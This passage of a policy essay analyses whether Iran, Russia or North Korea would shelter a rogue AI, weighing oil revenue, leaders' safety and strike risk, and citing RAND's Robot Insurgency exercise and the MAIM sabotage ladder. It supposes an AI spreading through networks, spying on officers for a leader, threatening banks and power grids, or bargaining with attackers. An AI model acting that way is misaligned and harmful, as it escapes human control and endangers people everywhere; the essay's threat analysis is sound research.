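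On 20 November, Euronews' *Iran readies tanker convoy at Kharg Island to test US oil blockade* (2026) reported that Iran had assigned crews and Iranian flags to more than 14 tankers to challenge the blockade. The tankers were at Kharg Island, the terminal that handles up to 90% of Iran's crude exports. Four days later, Brooks judged that the blockade was still holding.

### Russia's revenue and the sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil

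Russia's federal budget received 8.48 trillion roubles from oil and gas in 2025, 24% less than in 2024. Oil prices fell for most of the year, and in October the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, which together produce about half of Russia's oil. Foreign refiners and banks that dealt with either company now risked secondary sanctions.

The sanctions reduced the price of Russian oil more than the amount sold. Urals, Russia's main export blend, averaged $53.70 a barrel for tax purposes in October 2025 and about $39 in December, while Brent fell much less. Russia still sold most of its oil, often through little-known trading companies, but buyers wanted a much larger discount.

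The Iran war then pushed prices back up. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) reports that Urals traded at about $45 before the fighting and reached $113.89 on 8 April. American waivers for Russian oil also helped by making buyers less worried about sanctions. In October the tax price averaged $101.50, according to Коммерсантъ's *Нефтегазовые доходы бюджета выросли в ноябре на 45% год к году* (2026).

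Even so, Russia's government received less from oil and gas than in 2025. The Insider, citing Reuters, attributes the fall to Ukrainian attacks on oil facilities, lower production and a stronger rouble, which reduces the rouble value of oil priced in dollars. Revenue improved in the autumn, with 971.2 billion roubles in October, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Reports $11.9 Billion in October Oil and Gas Revenue* (2026), and 768.6 billion in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026). Revenue for the first eleven months was about 7.2 trillion roubles, a tenth less than in the same months of 2025.

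A Russian official may conclude from the past year that losing a buyer's goodwill hurts, but not for long. The large discount of December 2025 lasted only until the next shortage. Ukrainian drone attacks did longer-lasting damage, and they will presumably continue whether or not Russia hosts an AI.

### India as the more movable buyer

In 2018 India was Iran's second-largest oil customer and got about a tenth of its imported crude from Iran. Sushma Swaraj, then India's foreign minister, said India observed only UN sanctions and not those of individual countries. But when the United States ended its waiver for Indian purchases in May 2019, Indian refiners stopped buying within weeks, and Iran lost sales of more than 400,000 barrels a day. The refiners needed access to dollar banking and could easily buy from Saudi Arabia, Iraq or the United States instead.

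India did not return as a significant customer. Iran offered discounted crude to Indian refiners while the June 2026 licence was in force, according to The Middle East Observer's *Iran Re-enters Asian Oil Race with Discounted Crude Offers* (2026). But the licence lasted only 15 days, and MarineLink's *Physical Crude Cargoes Drop as Middle Eastern Supply Rises* (2026) reported that Asian refiners had already booked cargoes for delivery up to August.

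India's purchases of Russian oil have varied much more. India bought very little before the invasion of Ukraine, but by 2025 Russia was its largest supplier. The 2025 figures below are approximate, and the 2026 figures come from the shipping data company Kpler.

| Period | Barrels a day | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | about 1.8 million | Russian oil was cheap |
| September–October 2025 | about 1.6 million | The US had raised its tariffs on India |
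| December 2025 | about 1.2 million | Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil were in force |
| July 2026 | 2.8 million | War had cut Gulf supplies, and US waivers applied |
| October 2026 | 2.05 million | Gulf supplies were recovering |
| November 2026 | 1.65 million | Gulf oil was cheaper |

The tariffs had little effect. In August 2025 President Trump doubled the rate on most Indian goods to 50% as a penalty for buying Russian oil, but the cost fell on exporters of clothing, jewellery and shrimp, who had no say in what refiners bought. The October sanctions threatened the refiners' own banking and sales, and their purchases of Russian oil fell by about a third from the November level. Trump removed the penalty tariff in February 2026, saying that India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil.

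Within weeks, the war had cut off much of India's usual supply from the Gulf. India turned back to Russia, and its imports of Russian crude reached an all-time high in July, according to Wickenden's *July 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). Outlook India's *Iran War Oil Crisis Explained* (2026) lists the American waiver among the reasons, along with the war and high prices.

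India's imports of Russian oil have fallen since July without any new American penalty. Prokerala's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026) attributes the fall to better supplies from Saudi Arabia and Iraq, high freight rates and smaller discounts on Russian crude. The Ukrainian news report *Мінус 40% від літнього рекорду* (2026) reports that Urals was selling in India for more than the Dubai benchmark while Gulf grades sold for less. Kpler expected India to buy around 1.5 million barrels of Russian oil a day in December and early 2027.

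The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026) reports the steepest discounts to Brent in more than three years, which seems to contradict this. But Brent and Dubai prices can diverge, and expensive freight to India can offset much of a discount. Either way, Indian refiners were choosing mainly on cost.

### If the seller were hosting a rogue AI

If convincing evidence emerged of a rogue AI in a Russian data centre, Washington would press India to stop buying Russian oil. India would also have some reason of its own to worry, because hundreds of millions of Indians pay by phone through a system that such an AI might attack. In the market of late 2026, India could give up Russian oil fairly cheaply, and its refiners had already cut their purchases by two fifths from the July peak for commercial reasons.

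India would probably not stop buying Russian oil completely. It has bought Russian weapons for decades and dislikes taking instructions from Washington, and its officials would want to see the evidence. Rosneft also owns 49% of Nayara Energy, whose large refinery in western India depends on Russian crude. Other refiners would most likely order fewer cargoes without announcing it. This would avoid a public quarrel but be a weak deterrent, because Moscow might think orders had fallen because prices had changed again.

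The loss can be roughly estimated from Russia's own forecast of about $94 billion in oil and gas revenue for 2026. India's 27% share of exports corresponds to some $26 billion of that. If India stopped buying for a year and Russia sold half the oil elsewhere, the budget would lose about $13 billion. A bigger discount on the rest of Russia's oil could roughly double the loss. If Moscow saw a one-in-five chance of all this happening after exposure, the expected loss would be around $5 billion, less than North Korea's hackers took from Binance in October. The one-in-five figure is a guess. Still, a $5 billion loss is clearly more than one would expect from the argument about saturation, though perhaps not enough to outweigh an AI that offered a military advantage.

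Pressure from India is a weaker threat to Iran because India no longer buys Iranian oil. Long sanctions generally drive off the customers who are easiest to frighten, so later threats against the remaining ones are less likely to work. Iran's remaining customer is China.

Beijing has simple ways to reduce purchases. The teapots depend on import quotas from the central government, and port authorities can refuse ships. In January 2025 the company that runs the main ports of Shandong province, where most teapots are, told them to turn away tankers under American sanctions. Deliveries became slower and more expensive for a while, but Iran and its customers found other ships and terminals. A strictly enforced national ban would be much harder to evade than one port company's rule. Beijing's decision to impose one would depend mostly on whether it thought the AI endangered China.

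### Stopping exports without the buyer

A common view is that economic pressure on Iran fails unless Washington also penalises China, because Iran can always sell to a customer that does not fear punishment. A CBS News headline from August 2026 reads: *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran by way of economic sanctions, China is key*. This view is a good account of the years before 2026, when Iranian exports recovered even as American sanctions increased.

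The blockade then cut exports to almost nothing without China's agreement or sanctions on China's large banks. So the view is right about sanctions but does not apply to naval force. It may still be right about ending the war. In November, after four months without normal oil income, Iran's government had not changed its position on the issue Washington cared about most. Its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said Iran would not let its enriched uranium leave the country, according to Ship & Bunker.

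Iran might refuse to give up a rogue AI under the same pressure. However, it has spent decades and great sums on its nuclear programme, and it would have had the AI for a few months at most. It might reasonably give up the AI to save its oil income even if it would never give up its uranium.

A blockade of Russia is far less plausible. Russia has nuclear weapons, and more than a fifth of its crude export income comes from oil sent by pipeline. It has also been putting its tankers under its own flag. Wickenden finds that 62 Russian-flagged ships carried 47% of the oil moved by its "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers it uses to avoid Western restrictions, up from 6% a year earlier. A foreign navy that boards one of these ships risks a direct clash with Moscow. The flag does not give complete protection, however. In January 2026, American forces seized a tanker that had adopted it during a chase.

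Western governments could instead bar their own companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil. This is another penalty they have not used, and they could impose it without help from China or India. Tankers owned or insured in the G7 countries and their allies still carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil in October. If those companies withdrew, Russia would need many more ships at short notice, and freight costs would rise.

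### When the world is short of oil

Governments punish oil sellers less when oil is scarce. The American waivers of 2026 are the plainest example. In October, shortly before the midterm elections, Trump also announced an agreement with Putin for Russia to supply more than 300,000 tonnes of diesel to American and world markets. Wickenden found that none of the diesel had reached an American port by the end of the month. That month, refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude sold €1.6 billion of fuel to countries that sanction Russia.

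A host exposed in April 2026, when Urals crude was above $110 a barrel, would have had good reason to expect its customers to keep buying. By late November this protection had weakened. gCaptain's *Iran War Oil Premium Evaporates as Global Crude Supplies Surge* (2026) describes ample supplies from Venezuela, Canada and the Middle East. A government cannot know what the oil market will be like when other states discover its AI, possibly years after it agreed to host. Iran can influence the market by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, but such attacks also invite further strikes on Iran.

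### Income that is already gone

While the blockade holds, other states can threaten only Iran's chance of selling oil by sea again. Suppose Iranian leaders see a 60% chance of normal exports over the next year if they refuse the AI, and a 30% chance if they host it and other states find out. If normal exports bring in $33 billion a year, being found out would reduce Iran's expected income by about $10 billion. That loss belongs in either T or R (lost sanctions relief), because counting it in both would exaggerate what Iran has at stake.

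Tehran has more to lose if it believes the blockade will end soon. Brooks thinks it does, because the Democrats' gains in the midterms mean that Iran "just has to hold out until January", when the new Congress sits. That belief would give the government good reason to avoid a new crime that might prolong the blockade. If its leaders instead expect the blockade to last for years whatever they do, the threat of losing oil income will hardly deter them.

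The blockade also makes hosting an AI more attractive. An AI that could earn or steal $3 billion a year would add less than a tenth to Iran's usable oil income in a normal year, by the estimate above. With exports near zero, that $3 billion might be one of the government's largest sources of foreign money. So cutting off a country's oil both weakens the threat against hosting and raises the benefit of hosting, V.

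### North Korea

None of this applies directly to North Korea, because it has no oil to sell. Its nearest equivalent is coal, but coal brings in far less, and UN sanctions already ban the trade. The danger for North Korea is losing the oil it buys. High world prices might make that danger slightly worse, since China and Russia could use the oil they send at home or sell it to someone who pays more.

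## The personal safety of leaders

Losing oil income or Chinese trade hurts a country, but its ruler may hardly feel it. In the 1990s a famine killed at least several hundred thousand North Koreans, yet Kim Jong Il stayed in power until he died in 2011. An assassination or kidnapping harms the ruler directly. The rule for hosting includes this risk as a separate term, lL, which is the added chance that the leader loses life or power multiplied by the size of that loss.

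A government can also outlast its ruler. After American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026, Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez took over and kept most of the government in place. So a threat to the leader may work even when the country has little left to lose, if the leader believes the threat and is the one who decides whether to host the AI.

### How leaders lose office

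The political scientist Hein Goemans argues that leaders care about how they lose office as well as whether they lose it. His paper *Which Way Out?* (2008) uses records of 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. A leader's exit counts as regular if it follows the country's own rules or customs, as in a retirement or election defeat. Exits through coups, revolts, assassinations and foreign interventions are irregular.

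Goemans then recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving office. About 8% of those who left in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left in an irregular way. Of the irregular group, about 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died at the hands of their enemies (these add up to 81% because of rounding).

Foreign forces removed 43 of these leaders, fewer than one in ten of the irregular removals. People in the leaders' own countries, often the army, removed most of the others. Autocrats had roughly a 3% chance of being removed irregularly within a year of taking office and a 14% chance within five years. If 80% of those removals led to punishment, the five-year risk of exile, prison or death was about 11%.

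Killings seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that 6.5% of non-Western rulers who left power after 1989 ended up in jail and 2% died violently. In Goemans' longer, worldwide record, 5% of leaders died violently within a year of losing office.

National poverty can still endanger a leader indirectly. Goemans found that irregular removals were more likely in poor countries and after weak growth, so a loss of trade might make a coup more likely. Any such increase in risk should be counted in l.

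Hosting an AI could also make a coup less likely. Chiozza and Goemans argue in a later book that leaders who expect a coup or revolution have little to lose from international conflict and much to gain, partly because a war can keep dangerous officers busy. Uganda's Idi Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978 largely to deal with a threat from his own army, though the war ended with his overthrow. An AI might instead protect a leader by reading officers' messages and uncovering a plot. If a leader thought this protection outweighed the added danger from abroad, l would be negative. Domestic enemies have removed far more leaders than foreign ones have, which gives that view some support.

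The research also contains a version of the saturation argument that applies to leaders personally. Goemans (2000) found that in regimes between democracy and dictatorship, leaders were likely to lose power and suffer exile, prison or death whether they lost a war moderately or disastrously. They therefore had a reason to keep fighting and hope for a recovery. Goemans uses this to explain why Germany and Russia refused to stop fighting the First World War.

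But the later figures show that even leaders in danger had more to lose. In these mixed regimes, leaders who had come to power irregularly had a 33% chance of irregular removal within five years if they stayed at peace, and a 62% chance if they started a war and lost it.

These risks also affect bargaining. In the formal model presented in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010), leaders concede more readily when the outcome has less effect on their hold on power and when losing power is less dangerous. A demand to hand over a rogue AI would lead to this kind of bargaining. Kim Jong Un might agree if he could do it quietly, but refuse if he thought his generals would see it as weakness and overthrow him.

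### The attacks on Iran's leaders

Israel began its twelve-day war on Iran in June 2025 by killing senior commanders. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) names Hossein Salami, the head of the Revolutionary Guards, and Mohammad Bagheri, the armed forces chief, among the dead. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, survived with severe wounds. Khamenei went into hiding. President Trump wrote that he knew where Khamenei was but would not kill him, "at least not for now".

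Khamenei died eight months later, on 28 February 2026, in the first hour of a joint American and Israeli attack. Axios' *Iranian state media confirms Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead* (2026) attributes his death to an Israeli strike. AFP reports that the strike hit a meeting of senior officials and killed members of his family. *Iranian Supreme Leader Khamenei dies after major attack* (Gambrell, Lidman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two countries had planned the operation for months. Trump said Khamenei had been "unable to avoid our Intelligence and Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems".

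AFP lists eleven prominent Iranians who died in the 2026 war, six of them on the first day. They include Shamkhani, Mohammad Pakpour and Abdolrahim Mousavi. Pakpour and Mousavi had replaced Salami and Bagheri, whom Israel killed in June 2025. Ali Larijani, the security chief, walked openly at a rally in Tehran in March, and an Israeli strike killed him the following week.

Khamenei's son Mojtaba survived the February attack and became supreme leader about a week later. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that in early July he did not attend his father's main funeral ceremonies or send a written message to them. Iranians had still not seen or heard him by 28 August, according to *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026).

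The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026) says that Mojtaba Khamenei communicates only through written statements. Iranian authorities said his injuries were superficial and that he was absent for security reasons, while Western intelligence reports described severe burns and leg wounds. AFP's *Mojtaba Khamenei’s absence signals shifting role for Iran leader* (2026) raises both security and injury as explanations, and both could be true.

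His absence makes it hard to say whose safety matters most in an Iranian decision about hosting a rogue AI. If he decides, his own safety matters most. If a few Guards commanders decide in his name, each would have to consider his own safety, and the list of the dead gives them reason to worry.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

American special forces trained for months on a replica of Maduro's compound, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026). Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Washington time on 2 January 2026. CBS News reports that more than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases, and that the helicopters carrying the raiding party flew 100 feet above the water.

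The force reached the compound at 1:01 a.m. and was back over the sea less than two and a half hours later, according to Fortune (2026). Maduro was heading for an armoured safe room, but commandos caught him before he could shut the door, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Cuba later said 32 of its military and security personnel had died. Many had reportedly been protecting Maduro.

*June 1 trial date set for Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, are in a Brooklyn jail and could face life in prison if convicted of drug trafficking. Both have pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set the trial for 1 June 2027. The Trump administration calls the raid that captured him a "surgical law enforcement operation", while Maduro calls himself a prisoner of war.

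Maduro's lawyers argue that heads of state are immune from foreign criminal courts. NPR's *Ex-Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro and wife seek to end drug charges case* (2026) quotes them as saying that no American court has ever tried a foreign leader whose own country recognised him as head of state when he was charged. This excludes Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian military ruler whom American forces captured in 1990, because he was never formally president. A New York court will consider the immunity claim on 17 December, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jueza de Nueva York evaluará inmunidad de Maduro el 17 de diciembre*.

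The American charges against Maduro dated from 2020 and had little visible effect on his safety for almost six years. A leader who hosted a rogue AI might face similar charges if the AI robbed American banks. The leader could easily ignore them at first, but a later American president could use them to justify a raid.

### Kim Jong Un and the 2022 nuclear law

Kim's main protection against such a raid is his nuclear arsenal. In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on when the country may use it. One article permits a nuclear strike if hostile forces attack the state leadership or the nuclear command, even with conventional weapons, or if North Korea judges that such an attack is imminent. Under another, nuclear forces will strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance, if an attack endangers the command system.

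The law is meant to remove the main reason to kill Kim, which is the hope that nobody else could order a launch. Kim had reason to worry about South Korea, which has openly planned since 2016 to target the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack and later set up a special forces unit to do so.

North Korean officers might not obey orders to launch after Kim's death, since a launch would probably get them killed too. But an attacker would take an enormous risk by assuming they would disobey. The threat of a launch would also not protect Kim from a coup, because his own generals would not be a foreign target.

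North Korea condemned the seizure of Maduro and fired ballistic missiles on 4 January 2026, the day after the raid. Kim said recent international events showed why the country had to strengthen its nuclear forces. The launch came just before South Korea's president left for a summit in Beijing, so Venezuela may not have been the main reason. After Khamenei's death, North Korea's Foreign Ministry denounced the attack on Iran as illegal aggression.

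Kim had tightened his security well before either event. South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers in October 2024 that he feared assassination, and that his guards were using vehicles that jam communications and trying to get equipment to detect drones. In January 2026 South Korea's Unification Ministry said he had replaced the heads of three units that guard him, but those changes appear to date from 2025. He has still travelled to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping.

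### Vladimir Putin and the court warrant

Putin called Khamenei's killing a murder that violated morality and international law. He was more careful about the raid on Maduro and said nothing about it in public for days, although Russia's Foreign Ministry condemned it as armed aggression. He was negotiating with Trump over Ukraine at the time and may not have wanted a quarrel.

Putin's security measures also predate these attacks. Russian journalists have reported that he travels by armoured train and has near-identical offices at several residences, which makes it hard to tell from a video where he is. Journalists have found a growing number of air-defence positions around his residence at Valdai. In December 2025 Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones against a presidential residence in the same region. Ukraine denied it, and American intelligence reportedly found that Ukraine had not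 targeted Putin or his residence.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on state or military sites its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. It does not commit Russia to avenging an attack on Putin himself. No foreign power is known to have killed or captured the leader of a nuclear-armed state.

Putin is also wanted by the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which issued a warrant for his arrest in March 2023, accusing him of unlawfully deporting children from occupied Ukraine. The court does not hold trials without the defendant present, and it has no police force, so it relies on its roughly 125 member states to arrest him if he visits. Russia, China, India and the United States are not members.

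The International Criminal Court's warrant has kept Putin away from some summits. He joined the BRICS summits of large emerging economies by video when two members of the court hosted them, South Africa in 2023 and Brazil in 2025. But Mongolia, also a member, received him with full honours in September 2024. The court ruled that Mongolia had broken its obligations, which made no practical difference to Putin. He visited another member, Tajikistan, in October 2025, and has travelled freely to non-members, including the United States.

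A second warrant would therefore add little to his difficulties, and hosting a rogue AI is not a crime under the court's statute. The existing warrant matters more for what would happen if he lost power. Krcmaric contrasts Amin, who lived comfortably in exile in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi, who fought to the death despite offers of refuge, and examines whether the threat of international prosecution explains the difference. If a warrant makes exile less safe, a leader has more reason to hold on to office by any means. By Debs and Goemans's reasoning, he would also be less willing to make concessions.

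### Caution or protection

Other leaders could draw opposite conclusions from what happened to Khamenei and Maduro. One is that they should avoid giving the United States or Israel a new reason to attack. Washington justified the killing of Khamenei by citing Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the capture of Maduro by citing drug charges. Hosting a rogue AI would provide another justification, perhaps a more persuasive one, because the AI could endanger people in every country.

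The other conclusion is that restraint did not save them. Iran had not built a nuclear weapon, and the February attack followed nuclear talks with the United States. Maduro had not threatened to attack American territory. A leader who thinks this way may want any protector he can get, including an AI.

Neither man is a perfect example of restraint. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs and had armed groups across the region, and American prosecutors accused Maduro of helping to ship thousands of tons of cocaine. But other leaders may notice that both men lacked nuclear weapons, while Kim, who has them, has received invitations to summits.

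Human protectors have a poor record of keeping leaders of sanctioned states safe. Maduro's Cuban guards, Russian-made air defences and partnership treaty with Moscow did not protect him. Iran also had a treaty with Russia, but it contained no promise to defend the country. A leader might conclude that an AI would be more reliable, because its survival would depend on the government that housed it. But the AI might accept a better deal from attackers, who could offer to leave it running on a computer abroad in exchange for the leader's location.

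An AI might help a leader avoid being located and bombed, though it could not stop a bomb once one was on its way. In June 2025 Israel reportedly traced Iranian commanders through their bodyguards' phones, and an AI monitoring those phones might have noticed the risk. An AI could also threaten to attack foreign banks or power grids if anyone killed the leader hosting it. Such a threat would resemble North Korea's nuclear law and would be most useful to a government without nuclear weapons. But to make the threat, the government would have to reveal that it was hosting the AI.

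The most dangerous time would probably be the first few months. Foreign governments might already be alarmed enough to attack, while the host had not yet shown that it could retaliate. Iran was in a similar position with its nuclear programme, which was advanced enough to provoke an attack but had not produced a weapon that could deter one. A leader who wants protection therefore has a strong reason to look for it elsewhere.

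### When a leader is already a target

A leader whom others are already trying to kill has less safety left to lose. Let h be the chance that foreign attackers kill or capture the leader anyway over some period, and let a be the chance that an attack prompted by the AI would do so. If the two dangers are independent, the added risk is

l = a(1 − h)

The invented figures below use 10% for a and, as in the earlier example, 500 for L. In the last row, a truce would cut the leader's risk from 50% to 10%. He thinks there is an even chance of a truce if he refuses the AI, and no chance if he hosts it and other states find out.

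| Leader's position | Risk if he refuses the AI | Risk if exposed as a host | l | lL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly safe | 2% | 11.8% | 9.8 points | 49 |
| Hunted, no truce possible | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 25 |
| Hunted, truce possible | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 125 |

Saturation appears in the second row, where the hunted leader has about half as much to lose as the safe one. But if a truce is possible, he has more to lose than anyone else in the table. Which case applies depends on whether he believes that refusing the AI would help to end the hunt, which is the assurance problem again. On the first day of the war, Trump offered members of the Revolutionary Guards immunity if they laid down their arms and "certain death" if they did not. After so many killings, few of them had much reason to trust the promise of immunity.

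The figure for a may also be higher for a hunted leader, because his enemies already have aircraft nearby and informants in place. If a were 20% in the second row, l would be 10 points, slightly more than for the safe leader.

Mojtaba Khamenei most closely resembles the hunted leader. Whether he belongs in the second or third row depends on how much he trusts American promises, and the collapse of the June 2026 agreement probably moved him towards the second. Kim and Putin are in the first row, but their nuclear weapons should make *a* much smaller than 10%. If *a* were 1%, *lL* would be only about 5. Because they are relatively safe, they have plenty to lose, but hosting an AI is also less likely to get them killed.

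### Evidence that would help to decide

These governments' actions since February 2026 do not suggest general caution. American investigators blamed North Korea for the Binance theft in October, and Washington blamed Iran for the attacks on ships that ended the truce in July. However, North Korean hackers have stolen cryptocurrency for years without anyone trying to kill Kim, so he may not see theft as personally dangerous. It is also unclear whether Mojtaba Khamenei ordered the attacks on ships or even knew about them in advance.

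Public statements are weak evidence of whether the killings have made a leader frightened or defiant, because either kind of leader would condemn them. Spending on bodyguards and bunkers is also weak evidence, because it makes sense in both cases.

Comparing leaders who have nuclear weapons with those who don't would be more useful. Leaders without them are the easiest to kill, so they should now be the most careful about starting banned weapons programmes if fear makes leaders cautious, and the keenest to start them if fear makes leaders look for protection. Iran's refusal to give up its enriched uranium is only weak evidence that leaders look for protection, because Iran took the same position before the attacks. A secret programme started by a country that had never had one would be clearer evidence.

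Records of private discussions, such as intercepted conversations or testimony from defectors, would be better still. They might show whether leaders blamed the fates of Khamenei and Maduro on provoking the United States or on being too weak to deter it. The most direct evidence would be how a government responded to finding a rogue AI on its own computers. A leader worried about provoking an attack would want it shut down before anyone abroad noticed, while one who wanted a protector would first want to know what it could do for him.

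## Exposure to military strikes

An air campaign can wreck a country's power stations, bridges and factories even if its leader survives. The rule for hosting counts that damage as M, and the added chance of it as m. Before a foreign government bombs a host, five things have to happen:

1. It discovers the AI.
2. It establishes that the host government is knowingly protecting the AI.
3. It judges the threat grave enough to justify force.
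4. It finds a target that it can hit.
5. It accepts the likely retaliation.

The first two steps together make up p, the chance of exposure. The other three make up m.

Two governments can see the same evidence and disagree about whether to strike. In 2007 Israel showed Washington photographs of a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies were confident it was a reactor but much less confident it belonged to a weapons programme, and President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel bombed it that September. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody attacked North Korea for its part in the project.

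### Discovery and attribution

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is plausible for very large ones, which need heavy power lines and give off a lot of heat. But satellite images cannot show what software a data centre is running.

Iran would probably have the most trouble keeping the secret. Israeli agents carried its nuclear archive out of a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and the killings of 2025 and 2026 suggest that they still have good sources. Foreign agencies have few informants in North Korea, but the country is so short of electricity that a new building that used a lot of it would attract attention. One more data centre would hardly stand out in Russia, but Russian officials are not good at keeping secrets from Washington. American intelligence learned of the plan to invade Ukraine months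 ahead.

Proving that a government knows about the AI is harder than finding the AI. Officials could say that it had broken into their computers and that they were victims too. The best evidence against them would be intercepted conversations or a defector's testimony, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to publish. A mistaken strike would also do serious harm. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a factory in Sudan that Washington had linked to nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and much of the evidence against it later looked weak.

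RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might react to a cyberattack when they do not know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants. About a third were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible until the second half, set a week later, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide.

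The participants wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. Smith and colleagues stress that these plans were incompatible, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help.

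None of the four runs included a state sheltering the AI. A hosted AI would be harder to deal with because two of the answers would be true at once. If the AI were in Pyongyang, some advisers would treat its attacks as North Korean attacks and ask for military options. Others would want to work with Beijing, and perhaps with Kim Jong Un, to switch it off. A host could exploit the disagreement by offering to help investigate.

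The exercises suggest that uncertainty about who was responsible for an attack would not always protect the host. Participants who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action before they had an answer. They also listed steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. Their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

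### How grave the threat would have to look

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known argument that governments would use force against a dangerous AI project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a vastly superior AI, because it would feel threatened whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

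Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with the model or quietly making its chips fail more often. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missiles or bombs on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary because the milder steps would work.

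The paper is mainly about the United States and China racing to build AI, so it applies only partly to hosting. It groups "small pariah states" with terrorists and describes them as less predictable than great powers. It recommends keeping advanced chips and models away from this group rather than relying on threats alone. This is close to the view that such states have nothing to lose. But the paper justifies attacks on the grounds that an uncontrolled AI endangers every country, and that reason would apply at least as strongly to a host as to a careless developer.

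Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be so reliable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first, based on uncertain intelligence about someone else's software. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argued that governments have no clear line at which sabotage becomes justified and could not be sure it would do more than delay a project.

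A rogue AI that attacked other countries would be a clearer case in one respect, since the attacks might leave little doubt that it was dangerous. The case would be much less clear if the AI spent its first year quietly doing research for its host, because foreign governments would have to decide how much they feared something that had not yet hurt them.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Such an agreement would make it easier to present hosting a rogue AI as a grave offence. But Burnham's proposal includes no threat of force, and Russia, a G20 member, could weaken the text.

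Governments' past actions are better evidence of when they would strike than their statements. Nobody bombed North Korea after the Binance theft, so large-scale stealing by a hosted AI would probably not provoke a strike, but deaths might. In May 2025 India bombed sites in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, coincidentally the same number as in the RAND scenario.

### The legal argument for an attack

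The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Some governments read the second exception broadly. They hold that if an armed group attacks from a country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop it, the victim may use force there without that government's consent. The United States relied on this doctrine when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Israel and Turkey have made similar arguments, as did Russia when it threatened Georgia over Chechen fighters in 2002.

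Mexico and Brazil have objected to the doctrine at the UN, and many international lawyers think a state may be attacked only if it bears responsibility for the original attack. The International Court of Justice has never endorsed the doctrine.

Lawyers developed the doctrine for armed groups of people, and an AI may not count as one. Its conduct would also have to amount to an armed attack. Most lawyers would say theft does not, while a cyberattack that killed people or wrecked a power grid might.

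An attacker might not need the doctrine against a government that openly protects an AI. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that the students' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders had endorsed it. By the same reasoning, a government that endorsed what its AI was doing could become responsible for it. The doctrine matters more for a government that has discovered an AI and says it cannot remove it.

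Force in self-defence must also be necessary, which would be hard to argue if copies of the AI would survive elsewhere after the data centre was bombed. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 despite legal doubts, although many governments condemned the attack. Such doubts would probably have more effect on allies deciding whether to lend air bases.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

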